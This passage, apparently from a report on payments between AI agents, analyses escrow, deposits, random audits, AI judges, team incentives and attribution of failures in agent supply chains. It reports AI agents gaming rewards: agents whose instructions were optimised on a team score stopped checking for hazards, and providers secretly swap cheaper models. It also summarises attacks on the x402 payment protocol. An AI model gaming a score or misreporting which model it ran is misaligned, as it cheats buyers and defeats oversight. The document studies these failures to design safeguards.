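The cap limits the money at risk at any one moment, so total losses can exceed it over time. If a buyer doesn't leave a review before the deadline, the system treats the missing review as neutral and releases the trust. A buyer that discovers a bad report only months later will have missed the deadline, and in the meantime the seller can use the same $20 of trust to cheat others. A cheat can also do honest work first to raise its cap, which increases with each good review.

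The cap also covers only payments that go through the network. In the forty-cent example, it would limit what buyers could lose paying for reports, but the user sent the $20,000 directly to the supplier. Sending that payment through AgentValve would have required $20,000 of unused trust between the user and the supplier. A new supplier probably would not have had that much, so the system would have refused the payment whether or not the supplier was honest.

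## Can escrow, deposits and checks protect the buyer?

Ratings and trust limits deter a seller by giving it something to lose later. A buyer can also protect itself within a single purchase by having payment held until the work is accepted or by taking a deposit from the seller, but both methods require someone to judge the work.

### Who bears the risk

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until someone accepts the work.

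| Order of payment | Buyer's risk | Seller's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pay first | The work is bad or never arrives | None, once the payment is final |
| Pay after delivery | None, since it can refuse to pay | The buyer keeps the work and doesn't pay |
| Escrow | The judge releases money for bad work | The judge refunds money for good work, or never decides |

x402 is close to paying first, because the seller normally keeps the result until the money has moved. Security researchers found in 2026 that this exchange could fail in both directions. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, produced cases of service without payment and of payment without service, and Ling and colleagues also obtained service without paying for it in full. In general terms, some sellers released work before the payment was final, and a signed payment was not tied to one particular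 request. Both teams reported the faults to vendors. They proposed that sellers record each payment before serving anything and tie it to a single request, and Ling and colleagues mention work at Coinbase to screen out duplicate settlements on Solana.

Collecting the money first is the simplest repair. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this on x402's reference software. Collecting first stopped unpaid work in both cases they had set up, but in two other cases the service failed after the buyer paid, and the buyer got nothing.

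Refunds on stablecoin payments depend on the seller's goodwill unless the two sides make an arrangement beforehand. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes one that works like a hotel's hold on a credit card. An escrow program holds the buyer's money for a limited time. The seller collects it after delivering, or returns some or all of it if the order falls through. Extensions to x402 already use the same pattern for refunds.

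Card chargebacks cover a narrow set of failures. According to *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing agents' purchases, they deal with merchants that don't deliver, charge the wrong amount, sell counterfeits or don't exist. They don't help a buyer whose own agent chose badly, and payments between agents have no equivalent. In the forty-cent example, the report agent delivered a report at the agreed price, so the buyer might have no grounds for a dispute even if it had paid by card.

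If the user had put the $20,000 payment to the supplier in escrow until the goods arrived, a bad report would have cost much less. A supplier that insists on payment in advance may refuse escrow, but that refusal would be useful information.

### A job under ERC-8183

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow program for agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The buyer is called the client and the seller the provider, and a third role, the evaluator, decides whether the provider gets paid. The forty-cent purchase would run like this:

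1. The user's agent creates a job that names the report agent, an evaluator and a deadline.
2. The two agents agree on $0.40, and the user's agent pays it into the program. It can't take the money back on its own after that.
3. The report agent writes the report and submits a reference to it, such as a short digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator approves the job, which pays the report agent (less any fees), or rejects it, which refunds the user's agent.
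5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a full refund.

The evaluator's decision is final, and the standard provides no way to appeal it. If the evaluator is offline and doesn't respond, the outcome defaults to the buyer, and the seller goes unpaid even if the work was good.

The buyer may name itself as evaluator. Escrow then amounts to payment after delivery with the money set aside, and the buyer could read the report and then reject it. In the standard's discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8183*, one participant asked why a buyer that has named someone else as evaluator can't release the money itself, which would be quicker in the usual case where nobody objects. Letting the buyer approve but not reject would add no risk for the seller.

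Escrow also costs more to run. An escrowed job takes five blockchain transactions, while an x402 payment takes one. If each transaction cost $0.0027, the median fee for posting a rating on Base, the five would cost about 1.4 cents, which is 3% of the price of the report and two thirds of the price of the model call.

### Who pays the evaluator?

The standard doesn't require anyone to pay the evaluator. In the sample program, the evaluator can receive a percentage of the price, but only if it approves the work. With a 5% fee, it earns 2 cents for approving the report. An evaluator that spends 1 cent on checking makes 1 cent if the report is good and loses 1 cent if it is bad, while one that approves every report without reading it makes 2 cents each time.

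Paying the evaluator a fixed fee for either verdict would remove that bias. One test project described in the *ERC-8183* thread switched from a percentage to a fixed fee per evaluation, though it did so because a percentage didn't suit small jobs. A fixed fee still doesn't reward careful evaluation. The buyer also chooses the evaluator, so an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to reject borderline work.

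The seller can interfere too. Another 2026 review, *SoK*, on the security of agentic commerce, warns of sellers that bribe evaluators, secretly control them, or fill the pool of candidates with fake ones. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread suggests assigning evaluators partly at random and requiring a deposit from each. Sun and colleagues work out how large the deposit must be. If a dishonest seller gains *g* from a wrongful payment and needs *t* evaluators to approve it, and each false approval has a probability *q* of costing the evaluator its deposit, bribery doesn't pay if each deposit is larger than

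*g / (t × q)*

Suppose the report agent submits a blank page for its $0.40 and the chance of exposing a false approval, *q*, is 10%. A single evaluator needs a deposit of more than $4, and if three have to approve, each needs more than $1.33. If the report is real but careless, it may be impossible to prove that the approval was wrong. *q* is then close to zero, and no practical deposit is large enough.

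A program can judge some work. Sun and colleagues set four tasks, each with one right answer (the digital fingerprint of a document), and ran them through the ERC-8183 escrow with different kinds of evaluator. They included dishonest and silent evaluators in the tests, so the results show which failures are possible but not how common they are.

| Who decides | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
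|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the evaluator's address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program, which only the evaluator can run | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the seller can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The program stopped every bad payment, but sellers who delivered good work still depended on an evaluator to run it. Letting sellers run the program themselves removed that dependence. Such a program could check a records lookup if the official registry published signed entries, but it could not check a due-diligence report.

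### How much do agents use escrow?

Existing escrow counts are rough. In December 2026, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* listed 17,872 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025, with 154 still open, and $170,215 settled between agents in total. Two months earlier, ASPERN's *Counterparty check* had listed 29,343 Cardano escrows and $1.0 million. All-time totals shouldn't fall, so what the tracker counts has presumably changed. Neither set of figures shows how many escrows ended in a refund. Nearly all the escrows in the December count have closed, but that could mean that buyers were satisfied, evaluators approve everything or deadlines passed.

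Larger companies have announced or proposed similar protections. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) reports that OKX announced its marketplace with escrow for complex work and instant payment for standard calls. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, has outlined a system in which AI and human arbitrators would decide whether to release payment for disputed work, but EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) notes that he did not describe it as live.

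### Random checks and the size of the penalty

Judging every two-cent call would cost too much, but a marketplace can check a few at random and punish cheating heavily. If cheating on a call gains the seller *g* and the marketplace checks a share *a* of calls, the penalty *F* deters cheating if

*a × F > g*

In the earlier example, a model provider gains 0.9 cents by swapping in a cheaper model on a two-cent call. If the marketplace checks 1% of calls, the penalty must exceed 90 cents, or 45 times the price, to deter the swap. A two-cent refund would be enough only if the marketplace checked more than 45% of calls.

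A seller that can leave the marketplace won't pay a 90-cent fine, so the marketplace has to hold the money in advance as a deposit. One deposit can cover many calls, but a seller may answer many of them before the first check comes back. To deter a seller from cheating on all of those calls and losing the deposit only once, the deposit has to exceed the total gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught.

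| Calls answered before the first result | Gain from cheating on all of them | Chance of being caught | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.009 | 1% | $0.90 |
| 100 | $0.90 | 63% | $1.42 |
| 1,000 | $9 | Over 99.9% | $9 |
| 10,000 | $90 | Practically certain | $90 |

A busy seller's deposit therefore comes to about 0.9 cents per outstanding call, less than half the price. It stays this small because the checks are fast. Even a $9 deposit would shut out many small sellers, as a high entry fee would. The deposit could be smaller for a seller that expects years of future sales, as with the stakes that deter theft.

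### When the check is wrong

Real checks miss some cheating and wrongly flag some honest work. If a check catches bad work with probability *h* and flags good work with probability *w*, the penalty must satisfy

*F > g / [a × (h − w)]*

because only the difference between the two rates gives the seller a reason to be honest. If *h* is 80% and *w* is 5%, the 90 cents rises to $1.20. An honest seller then loses 1% × 5% × $1.20, or 0.06 cents per call, to penalties it doesn't deserve.

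At the smallest penalty that works, that loss is

*g × w / (h − w)*

per call. The share of calls checked has dropped out. Checking more often allows a smaller penalty, but honest sellers lose the same amount overall, and they will eventually leave or charge more. The way to reduce their loss is to make the check more accurate. Suppose the seller forfeits the deposit only if a second, independent check agrees with the first. The chance of catching bad work falls to 64%, but the chance of flagging good work falls to 0.25%. The penalty rises to about $1.41, and the honest seller's loss drops to less than 0.004 cents per call. This depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently.

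### Why checkers stop checking

A marketplace could let anyone check a seller's work and collect the seller's deposit if they find cheating. Suppose it costs 2 cents to check a call by running it again, and finding cheating earns 90 cents. Checking is then profitable only if sellers cheat on more than 2.2% of calls (2/90). When cheating falls below that level, checkers lose money and stop, which makes cheating safe again. In this example, the reward can therefore hold cheating down to about 2% but not eliminate it.

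Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and colleagues coined the term "verifier's dilemma" in 2015, when they studied whether people running computers on the Ethereum network would bother to verify one another's work. Paying for every check doesn't solve the dilemma, because a checker can take the fee and report that all is well without checking.

One solution is to plant bad answers, as Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017 for TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation. A TrueBit checker that finds a planted error can win a jackpot. A marketplace could instead pay checkers a fee and take a deposit from any that approves a planted error. If one in a hundred checked calls is a plant, a checker that approves a call without checking it saves 2 cents and has a 1% chance of losing its deposit, so a deposit above $2 makes checking worthwhile. A trusted party still has to produce convincing bad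 answers and keep them secret.

Paying checkers this way is affordable. Running 1% of two-cent calls again adds 0.02 cents to the average call.

### What different checks prove

Rerunning a call is most useful as a check when the call has one right answer. Language models can give different answers to the same request, even with randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests with that setting to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, and the outputs never all matched exactly. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. The statistical audits of a seller's text avoid this problem by comparing many answers, but they can't show whether the seller handled one particular call honestly.

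Hardware attestation can protect the buyer from a provider that swaps models. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that signs a statement of exactly which software and model it ran. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one graphics processor. The processor produced 3% less text per second with 64 requests running at once, and 15% less with a single request. The wait for the first word grew by 9% to 16%. For a provider that spends 1 cent on a call, a 3% increase in cost is 0.03 cents. The buyer has to trust the maker of the processor, and the provider has to agree to use attestation, which a provider that makes 0.9 cents by swapping models won't do voluntarily.

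A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular computation produced a particular answer, so the buyer doesn't have to trust the hardware. It can also keep the model secret. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported generating a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. Newer systems may be faster, but that is much longer than the 65 seconds before the authorization in x402's sample payment expires.

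A cheaper approach is to accept every result unless someone challenges it within a set period, and to work out who was right only if they do. This costs little when nobody objects, but it relies on someone checking, so the verifier's dilemma still applies. The seller also has to wait for its money.

| Check | Added cost | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the call again | The price of another call | That two runs agree | Which is right, and whether honest runs should agree |
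| Hardware attestation | About 3% to 16% in one test | Which program and model ran | Whether the answer is correct |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Many times the cost of the answer | That a stated computation was done properly | Whether the answer is correct, unless the proof covers that too |
| Open challenge period | Little, unless there is a dispute | That nobody objected in time | Whether anybody looked |
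| AI judge | At least one more model call | That another model approves | Whether the judge is right |

A provider can run the promised model and still return a wrong answer. In the forty-cent example, the model provider could prove that it ran exactly the model the summarising agent paid for. But if the registry entries were out of date, the model would have accurately summarised the wrong facts, and the buyer would receive a false report despite the valid proof. Attestation and proofs deal with model substitution, the problem for which the buyer of a raw model call most needs them. Sun and colleagues make the general point that a proof shows the work is acceptable only if the statement it proves includes the buyer's conditions.

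### AI judges

For work that needs judgement, the obvious evaluator is another language model. Sun and colleagues gave 14 models the same 120 answers from a public collection that people had already rated for helpfulness. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 3 out of 4, which made 48 good and 72 bad.

The table shows results for four Qwen models. The last two columns give the results of the earlier formulas for the two-cent call, with 1% of calls checked and every answer a judge did not approve counted as flagged.

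| Judge | Bad answers approved | Good answers not approved | Penalty needed | Honest seller's loss per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 | 4 of 48 | $7.20 | 0.60 cents |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 17 of 48 | $3.50 | 1.24 cents |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 | 19 of 48 | $2.64 | 1.05 cents |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 | 25 of 48 | $3.50 | 1.82 cents |

An honest provider earns 1 cent per call, so three of these judges would each wipe out its profit. The smallest judge would not, but it approves so much bad work that the penalty has to be 360 times the price. Stricter judges in this group caught more bad answers mainly by refusing more answers overall, including good ones.

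These figures probably understate how well AI judges would catch outright fraud. Many of the answers were close to the cutoff, where people also disagree, and three of the four models are small enough to run on a personal computer. A judge comparing a report with a precise list of requirements should do better. Still, a marketplace should measure a judge's errors on the kind of work sold there before using its rulings to confiscate anyone's deposit.

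One hosted model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it reached its output limit before finishing. An ERC-8183 escrow would have refunded the buyer at the deadline in each of those cases, however good the work was.

Adding judges helped little. When Sun and colleagues required models from two different companies to agree, the second model didn't object to any of the 17 bad answers that the first had approved and both had scored. Committees of one, three, five and seven small models typically approved 44 or 45 of the 72 bad answers, whatever their size, because most of the models were lenient individually and the majority decided the vote.

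Judges may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data or read the same misleading text. If the errors of *n* judges have a correlation of *ρ*, the committee carries about as much information as

*n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. Larger deposits don't help here, since a judge that is honestly mistaken hasn't taken a bribe.

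### Paying by result

The buyer can make the payment depend on the result instead of paying a fixed price and punishing bad work. Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen worked out such contracts for language models in 2024. In their setup, the seller privately chooses which language model to run, an automatic test scores the text, and the contract sets a payment for each score.

Suppose the advertised model costs 1 cent per call and passes the test 95% of the time, while a cheaper one costs 0.1 cents and passes 60% of the time. If the buyer pays only for a pass, the payment must be at least 2.57 cents (0.9/0.35) for the extra 35 percentage points to make up for the 0.9 cents the seller could save by using the cheaper model. At that price, an honest seller would receive 2.44 cents on average for a call that costs it 1 cent. The buyer pays extra because a single test doesn't distinguish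 the two models well.

As with known-answer tests, ten calls distinguish the advertised model from the cheap one better than one call does. Suppose the buyer pays 11 cents for a batch of ten calls only if at least nine pass. The seller then gets paid 91% of the time if it uses the advertised model and less than 5% of the time if it uses the cheap one. It no longer gains by using the cheap model for some or all of the calls, and the buyer spends about 10 cents per batch instead of 24. But an honest seller would only just cover its costs, and it would get nothing for about one batch in eleven.

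A buyer usually doesn't know what each model costs the seller to run, so in their 2024 paper Saig and colleagues looked for contracts that work across a range of possible costs. Their main result is a proof that the best of these contracts correspond to the best statistical tests for telling the models apart. In their experiments, not knowing the exact costs made the contracts only slightly more expensive.

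When payment depends on a test, the seller will work on whatever the test measures. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. A summarising agent paid for covering every registry entry will cover them all but may put less effort into checking whether they make sense. The seller may also refuse hard requests to protect its pass rate. If the buyer runs the test, it can falsely report a failure to avoid paying, so the two sides again need an evaluator they both trust.

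Sometimes the real outcome can replace the test, but it may come late and depend mostly on luck. Suppose the report agent were paid its forty cents only if no supplier it approved failed within a year. It would wait a year for the money, lose it when a sound company had bad luck, and do best by approving almost nobody. Also paying it for correct warnings would reduce its bias against approving suppliers, but a buyer that heeds a warning never deals with the supplier and may not find out whether the warning was right.

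## What changes when a paid agent hires other agents?

Paying by result is simplest when one seller produces the result. The forty-cent report depends on a report agent, a records agent and a summarising agent, but the user's agent deals only with the report agent. Hiring other agents affects how often the report is right, how much effort each seller has reason to put in, and what the user pays.

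### How errors build up

In Mittal's example, three steps are each right 85% of the time. If every step is necessary and the errors are independent, the final result is right 61% of the time (0.85³). Mittal points out that no agent in the chain reports any trouble. With ten such steps, the result would be right 20% of the time.

Checking each piece of work before passing it on helps because the seller can then fix any errors, or the chain can stop if the seller can't. The table assumes that each check catches 80% of errors and never flags good work.

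| What happens to errors | Right report | Wrong report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Chain stops at every error caught | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| Sellers repair half of the errors caught | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| Sellers repair three quarters of the errors caught | 83% | 8% | 9% |

Just stopping the chain cuts wrong reports from 39% to 7%. A user about to pay $20,000 in advance is much better off with no report than with a wrong one.

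Both repair rates in the table are close to measured ones. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that checked their own work on computer tasks repaired about half of the errors they found. Their warnings were right 93% of the time, but an all-clear was weak evidence that the work was correct. *ActuBench* (2026) used a separate agent to check exam questions for actuaries. That agent flagged about three in five questions, far more than the drafting model flagged when it checked its own work. Roughly three quarters of the flagged questions passed a second check after one repair.

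*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) notes that an agent can add errors of its own, so checking only its inputs isn't enough. Even if the report agent checked the registry entries and the summary perfectly, the report would still be wrong 15% of the time if nobody checked it.

### When a second opinion repeats the mistake

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the seller will catch far fewer than 80% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

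*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect among 15 models tested on 305 legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but it would still help a buyer that didn't know which model was best, because the average model scored only about 75%.

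Checking a hired agent's work is less reliable when the same model does both the work and the checking. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

Having a different model review the work may help if that model is good enough. Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and scripts in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a top model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model did no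 better than the model that wrote the material.

Leading models don't always make the same mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three of them checked agents' work against lists of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. Their errors may overlap more when a question has one tempting wrong answer than when there are many things to miss in a long piece of work.

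*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that a checker can inherit a misunderstanding by reading the explanation or tests of the agent that did the work. It is safer to give the checker the original request and sources. This still fails if the source is out of date, so the report agent would do better to consult a second source, such as court records.

### Why shared pay weakens effort

A seller can often become more reliable by spending more, for example on a better model. Suppose three agents split the buyer's payment equally, and each could spend 4 cents on an improvement that adds 9 cents to the value of the result. Even if the buyer pays the full 9 cents extra, the agent that made the improvement gets only 3, so it loses a cent. The other two agents have the same incentive, and if none of the three makes its improvement, they forgo a total gain of 15 cents (27 − 12).

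Changing the split doesn't solve this if only the total is visible. When all three agents make their improvements, they have 27 extra cents to share. When one doesn't, they have 18, and nobody can tell which agent held back. To keep all three working, the rule would have to pay each of them at least 4 cents less whenever the total fell to 18. Those cuts add up to 12 cents, but the total has fallen by only 9. Holmstrom (1982) proved more generally, in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, that if a team shares out exactly what it earns and individual effort is hidden, no sharing rule can induce efficient effort from everyone.

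The solution is for the team to receive less than it earned if the result is poor. In the example, someone outside the team would have to take at least 3 of the 18 cents. Holmstrom had a principal, the party the team works for, run this scheme. The penalty is hard to enforce because, once the work is done, the agents would gain by sharing those 3 cents too. The principal also gains 3 cents if an agent fails, so it has a reason to want a failure.

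Group pay also exposes careful agents to other agents' mistakes. Suppose that 1 cent of effort raises an agent's chance of getting its own step right from 60% to 85%, and that the other two steps are each right 85% of the time. To make the effort worthwhile, a bonus for the agent's own step must be at least 4 cents, and a bonus for the whole result must be at least 5.5 cents. At these minimums, a careful agent earns an average of 3.4 cents under either bonus, but it misses the bonus for the whole result 39% of the time and the bonus for its own step only 15% of the time. In a ten-step chain, it would miss the bonus for the whole result 80% of the time.

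A small seller may be unable to bear that risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work for agents who dislike risk. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when only joint output is visible.

Some AI agents follow these incentives closely. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could either earn 0.35 by answering its own question or pay a fee to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. Uncovering the hazard was worth 1 to the team, so a selfish agent should do it only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra all switched from answering to helping close to that threshold.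 Sol went from never helping just below it to always helping just above it.

With scripted partners, Fable 5 helped more often, in 98% of the cases where it lost by helping. In the full game, however, it helped only 6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any fee.

Rewarding only the team's result can also teach agents to skip the work. When Malenfant optimised the instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 using the game's overall score, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped looking for hazards. They had learned that the option with the highest stated value was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% without this pattern and to zero with the pattern reversed. A report agent rewarded only for correct predictions might likewise stop buying records and judge suppliers by their country or industry.

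### When the orchestrator keeps the remainder

In an x402 chain, each seller charges a fixed price and the orchestrator keeps what is left of the buyer's payment. This gives the orchestrator a stronger incentive to improve the result than an equal share would. If spending 4 cents improves the result enough that the buyer will pay 9 cents more, the orchestrator keeps the other 5. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that whoever keeps the remainder also has good reason to monitor everyone else.

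The other sellers have less reason to improve their work, because their return on an improvement drops from 3 cents to nothing. The orchestrator can correct this if it can observe the quality of each seller's work, even without observing effort directly. It could then pay the records agent 5 cents extra for an improvement worth 9 cents, or stop buying from a careless seller.

The buyer's payment also has to rise with quality, or the orchestrator keeps the most by buying nothing.

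### Sharing credit by rerunning the work

An orchestrator that wanted to pay sellers by contribution could use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the value of the result when agents join the team one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose the report agent could produce on its own a report worth 10 cents, one worth 25 cents with the registry entries, and one worth 40 cents with both the entries and a summary. The summarising agent adds nothing without the entries, and no report can be produced without the report agent.

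| Order in which agents join | Report agent adds | Records agent adds | Summarising agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, records, summary | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Report, summary, records | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Records, report, summary | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Records, summary, report | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary, report, records | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Summary, records, report | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 22.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

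On these numbers, the records agent would receive 12.5 cents instead of its price of 5 cents, and the summarising agent would receive 5 cents instead of 10.

A fair share can still be too small to induce effort. If improving the registry entries cost the records agent 4 cents and added 9 cents only when all three agents took part, the Shapley value would give the records agent 3 cents, the same as an equal split and less than its cost. If the improvement added 9 cents even without the summarising agent, the records agent would receive 4.5 cents, enough to cover its cost.

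The main difficulty is that most of the table describes teams that never worked together. Three agents can form seven different teams, and ten can form 1,023. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes Shapley methods as often requiring too much computation because of these extra combinations. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) suggest, but did not test, replaying the record of a finished job up to the first turn of the agent being removed, then continuing without that agent.

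Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, tested a narrower method that measures the value of one message by replacing it with alternatives and rerunning everything that follows. With a team of two agents, the ranking from four reruns per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking from 16 reruns. Two rankings from 16 reruns had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so four reruns were nearly as good. A model trained to predict the values had a correlation of only 0.29. The method is unbiased only if the record contains everything that affects the later steps, or if the rerun can redraw any random part.

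Separate sellers are unlikely to meet that condition, because they keep their instructions and memory private and may change models between runs. They would also charge for every rerun. Someone also has to value each version of the report, and the user's agent can't do that even for the version it bought. The method is therefore much better suited to a team with a single owner.

### A markup at every stage

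When several firms each sell a necessary part of a product, they can charge more in total than a monopolist would. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot showed this in 1838 with copper and zinc, which together make brass.

Suppose that buyers want *1 − P* units at a total price of *P*, and that production costs nothing. A single owner of both parts earns *P(1 − P)*, which is highest at a price of ½. If two owners set their prices separately, the first earns

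*p₁ × (1 − p₁ − p₂)*

which is highest when *p₁ = (1 − p₂)/2*. The second owner faces the same problem, so each charges ⅓. Buyers pay ⅔ in total and buy ⅓ of a unit instead of ½. The sellers lose too, earning 2/9 between them instead of ¼, because neither takes account of the sales that its price costs the other.

A chain of resellers can be worse. If the first seller sets a price and the second adds its own markup, the first charges ½ and the second charges ¾.

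| Sellers needed | Total price with one owner | Total price when sellers set prices at the same time | Final price when each marks up the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 |

These results assume each part has only one seller. If several equally good summarising agents compete, they push the price of a summary towards its cost. In the two-part example, once competition brings one part's price down to its cost of zero, the owner of the other charges ½, so the total is the same as under a single owner. The danger is greatest when one firm controls something every report needs, such as the only feed of a country's company registry.

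Some markup at each stage may even be worth paying, because it gives sellers future profit to lose if buyers catch them cheating.

### The forty-cent report again

Suppose one supplier in twenty would take the $20,000 and disappear, and a correct report would reveal this. If each of the three steps is right 85% of the time, wrong reports cost an average of $386 per user (5% × 38.6% × $20,000). If a second lookup from a different source cost 5 cents and raised the reliability of the records step to 95%, the report would be right 69% of the time, saving the user about $72 on average.

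At those stakes, stacked markups hardly matter. The user would still gain if the agents' markups raised the price of the second lookup to a dollar. Markups matter more for two-cent calls that a buyer makes thousands of times.

Effort is the harder problem. The second lookup would cut the report agent's earnings from 25 cents to 20, and the user's agent couldn't tell that the report had improved. The report agent could charge 50 cents for a double-checked report, but a rival could skip the second lookup and charge the same. The user's agent needs some evidence of what the agents further down the chain did.

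### Passing work and authority down a chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes rules for handing work from one agent to another. It describes a design and reports no tests.

Its rule for dividing work is that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If not, the agent should split the task until each part can be checked. A registry lookup meets this standard, but deciding whether a supplier is trustworthy may not, however finely the agent divides it. Splitting also adds steps that can fail and sellers that want a markup, so it helps only if the checks catch enough errors to outweigh both. The experiments on checking support the general idea, but they didn't involve separate owners with a financial reason to pass bad work.

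Each agent would check the sellers it hired, sign a report on their work and send it up the chain with its own result. The user's agent would then judge the report agent's work and whether it had checked the others properly. A signature proves who made a statement, but not that it is true, and the report agent has a reason to praise sellers it chose. It could also collude with them. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) studied agents who work in sequence and can collude using information that the principal lacks. They found that when there is a limit to what each agent can lose, how the agents divide the gains matters, so the principal has to consider this when deciding how to delegate.

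Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent party certify how well an agent monitors others. A receipt signed by the records agent would be simpler evidence, and x402's optional extension already allows such receipts. Two receipts from different records agents would show that the report agent paid for the second lookup, but not that it used the result. They would also reveal the report agent's suppliers, and Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent may have reason to hide its suppliers from its clients.

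They say an agent should pass on only the permissions each part of the task requires. The summarising agent needs to read the registry entries, but it doesn't need the user's name or access to the user's wallet. This limits the damage a bad seller can do, even if nobody detects it. They also want agents to question ambiguous requests instead of passing them on. Finally, they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask for new authority.

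All of this adds overhead, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that simple, low-stakes tasks should skip most of it. Such tasks presumably include a two-cent model call.

Whether anyone can impose such rules depends on who controls the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems run by one organisation, shared systems with agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. An organisation that runs every agent can require checks at each step, but the user in the example controls only the first buyer. A marketplace operator has more power than the user because it could refuse to list report agents that don't supply receipts for the data they claim to have bought.

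## Can the failing call be found afterwards?

Receipts would also help after something goes wrong. When the user in the forty-cent example loses the $20,000, an investigator has to find out which call failed, which agent answered it, and which person or firm is responsible for that agent. Knowing one doesn't reveal the others. The investigator might establish that the registry entries were out of date without learning which agent supplied them, or trace a payment to a wallet whose owner is unknown.

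### What payment records prove

If each payment settles separately, the purchase leaves four transfers on the blockchain, worth 57 cents in total. Each records only that one address paid another a certain amount at a certain time, not the request, the answer, the model used or the buyer's reason for choosing that seller. Nothing links the transfers to one another, so if the report agent bought 1,000 lookups from the same records agent that day, the blockchain doesn't show which one went into this report.

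Even the addresses can mislead. Ling and colleagues warn that the facilitator appears as the sender of an x402 transfer although someone else signed the payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that with escrow, the seller's money arrives in a separate transfer, possibly at a different address from the wallet the agent has declared. According to a proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, the buyer's confirmation contains only a reference issued by the facilitator, so an auditor can't check a saved copy without contacting that facilitator.

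Hodge gives three reasons why attribution (establishing who is responsible) breaks down when an agent pays. First, most owners haven't declared their agents' addresses. Second, no person approves each payment, so there is no point at which to confirm or hold it. Third, agents make so many small payments that they stay under nearly every limit on value but exceed nearly every limit on number, so controls designed for people's payments don't work on them. In the example, a check for large transfers would flag only the $20,000, which never passed through any of the sellers.

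### How much of the chain can be recovered?

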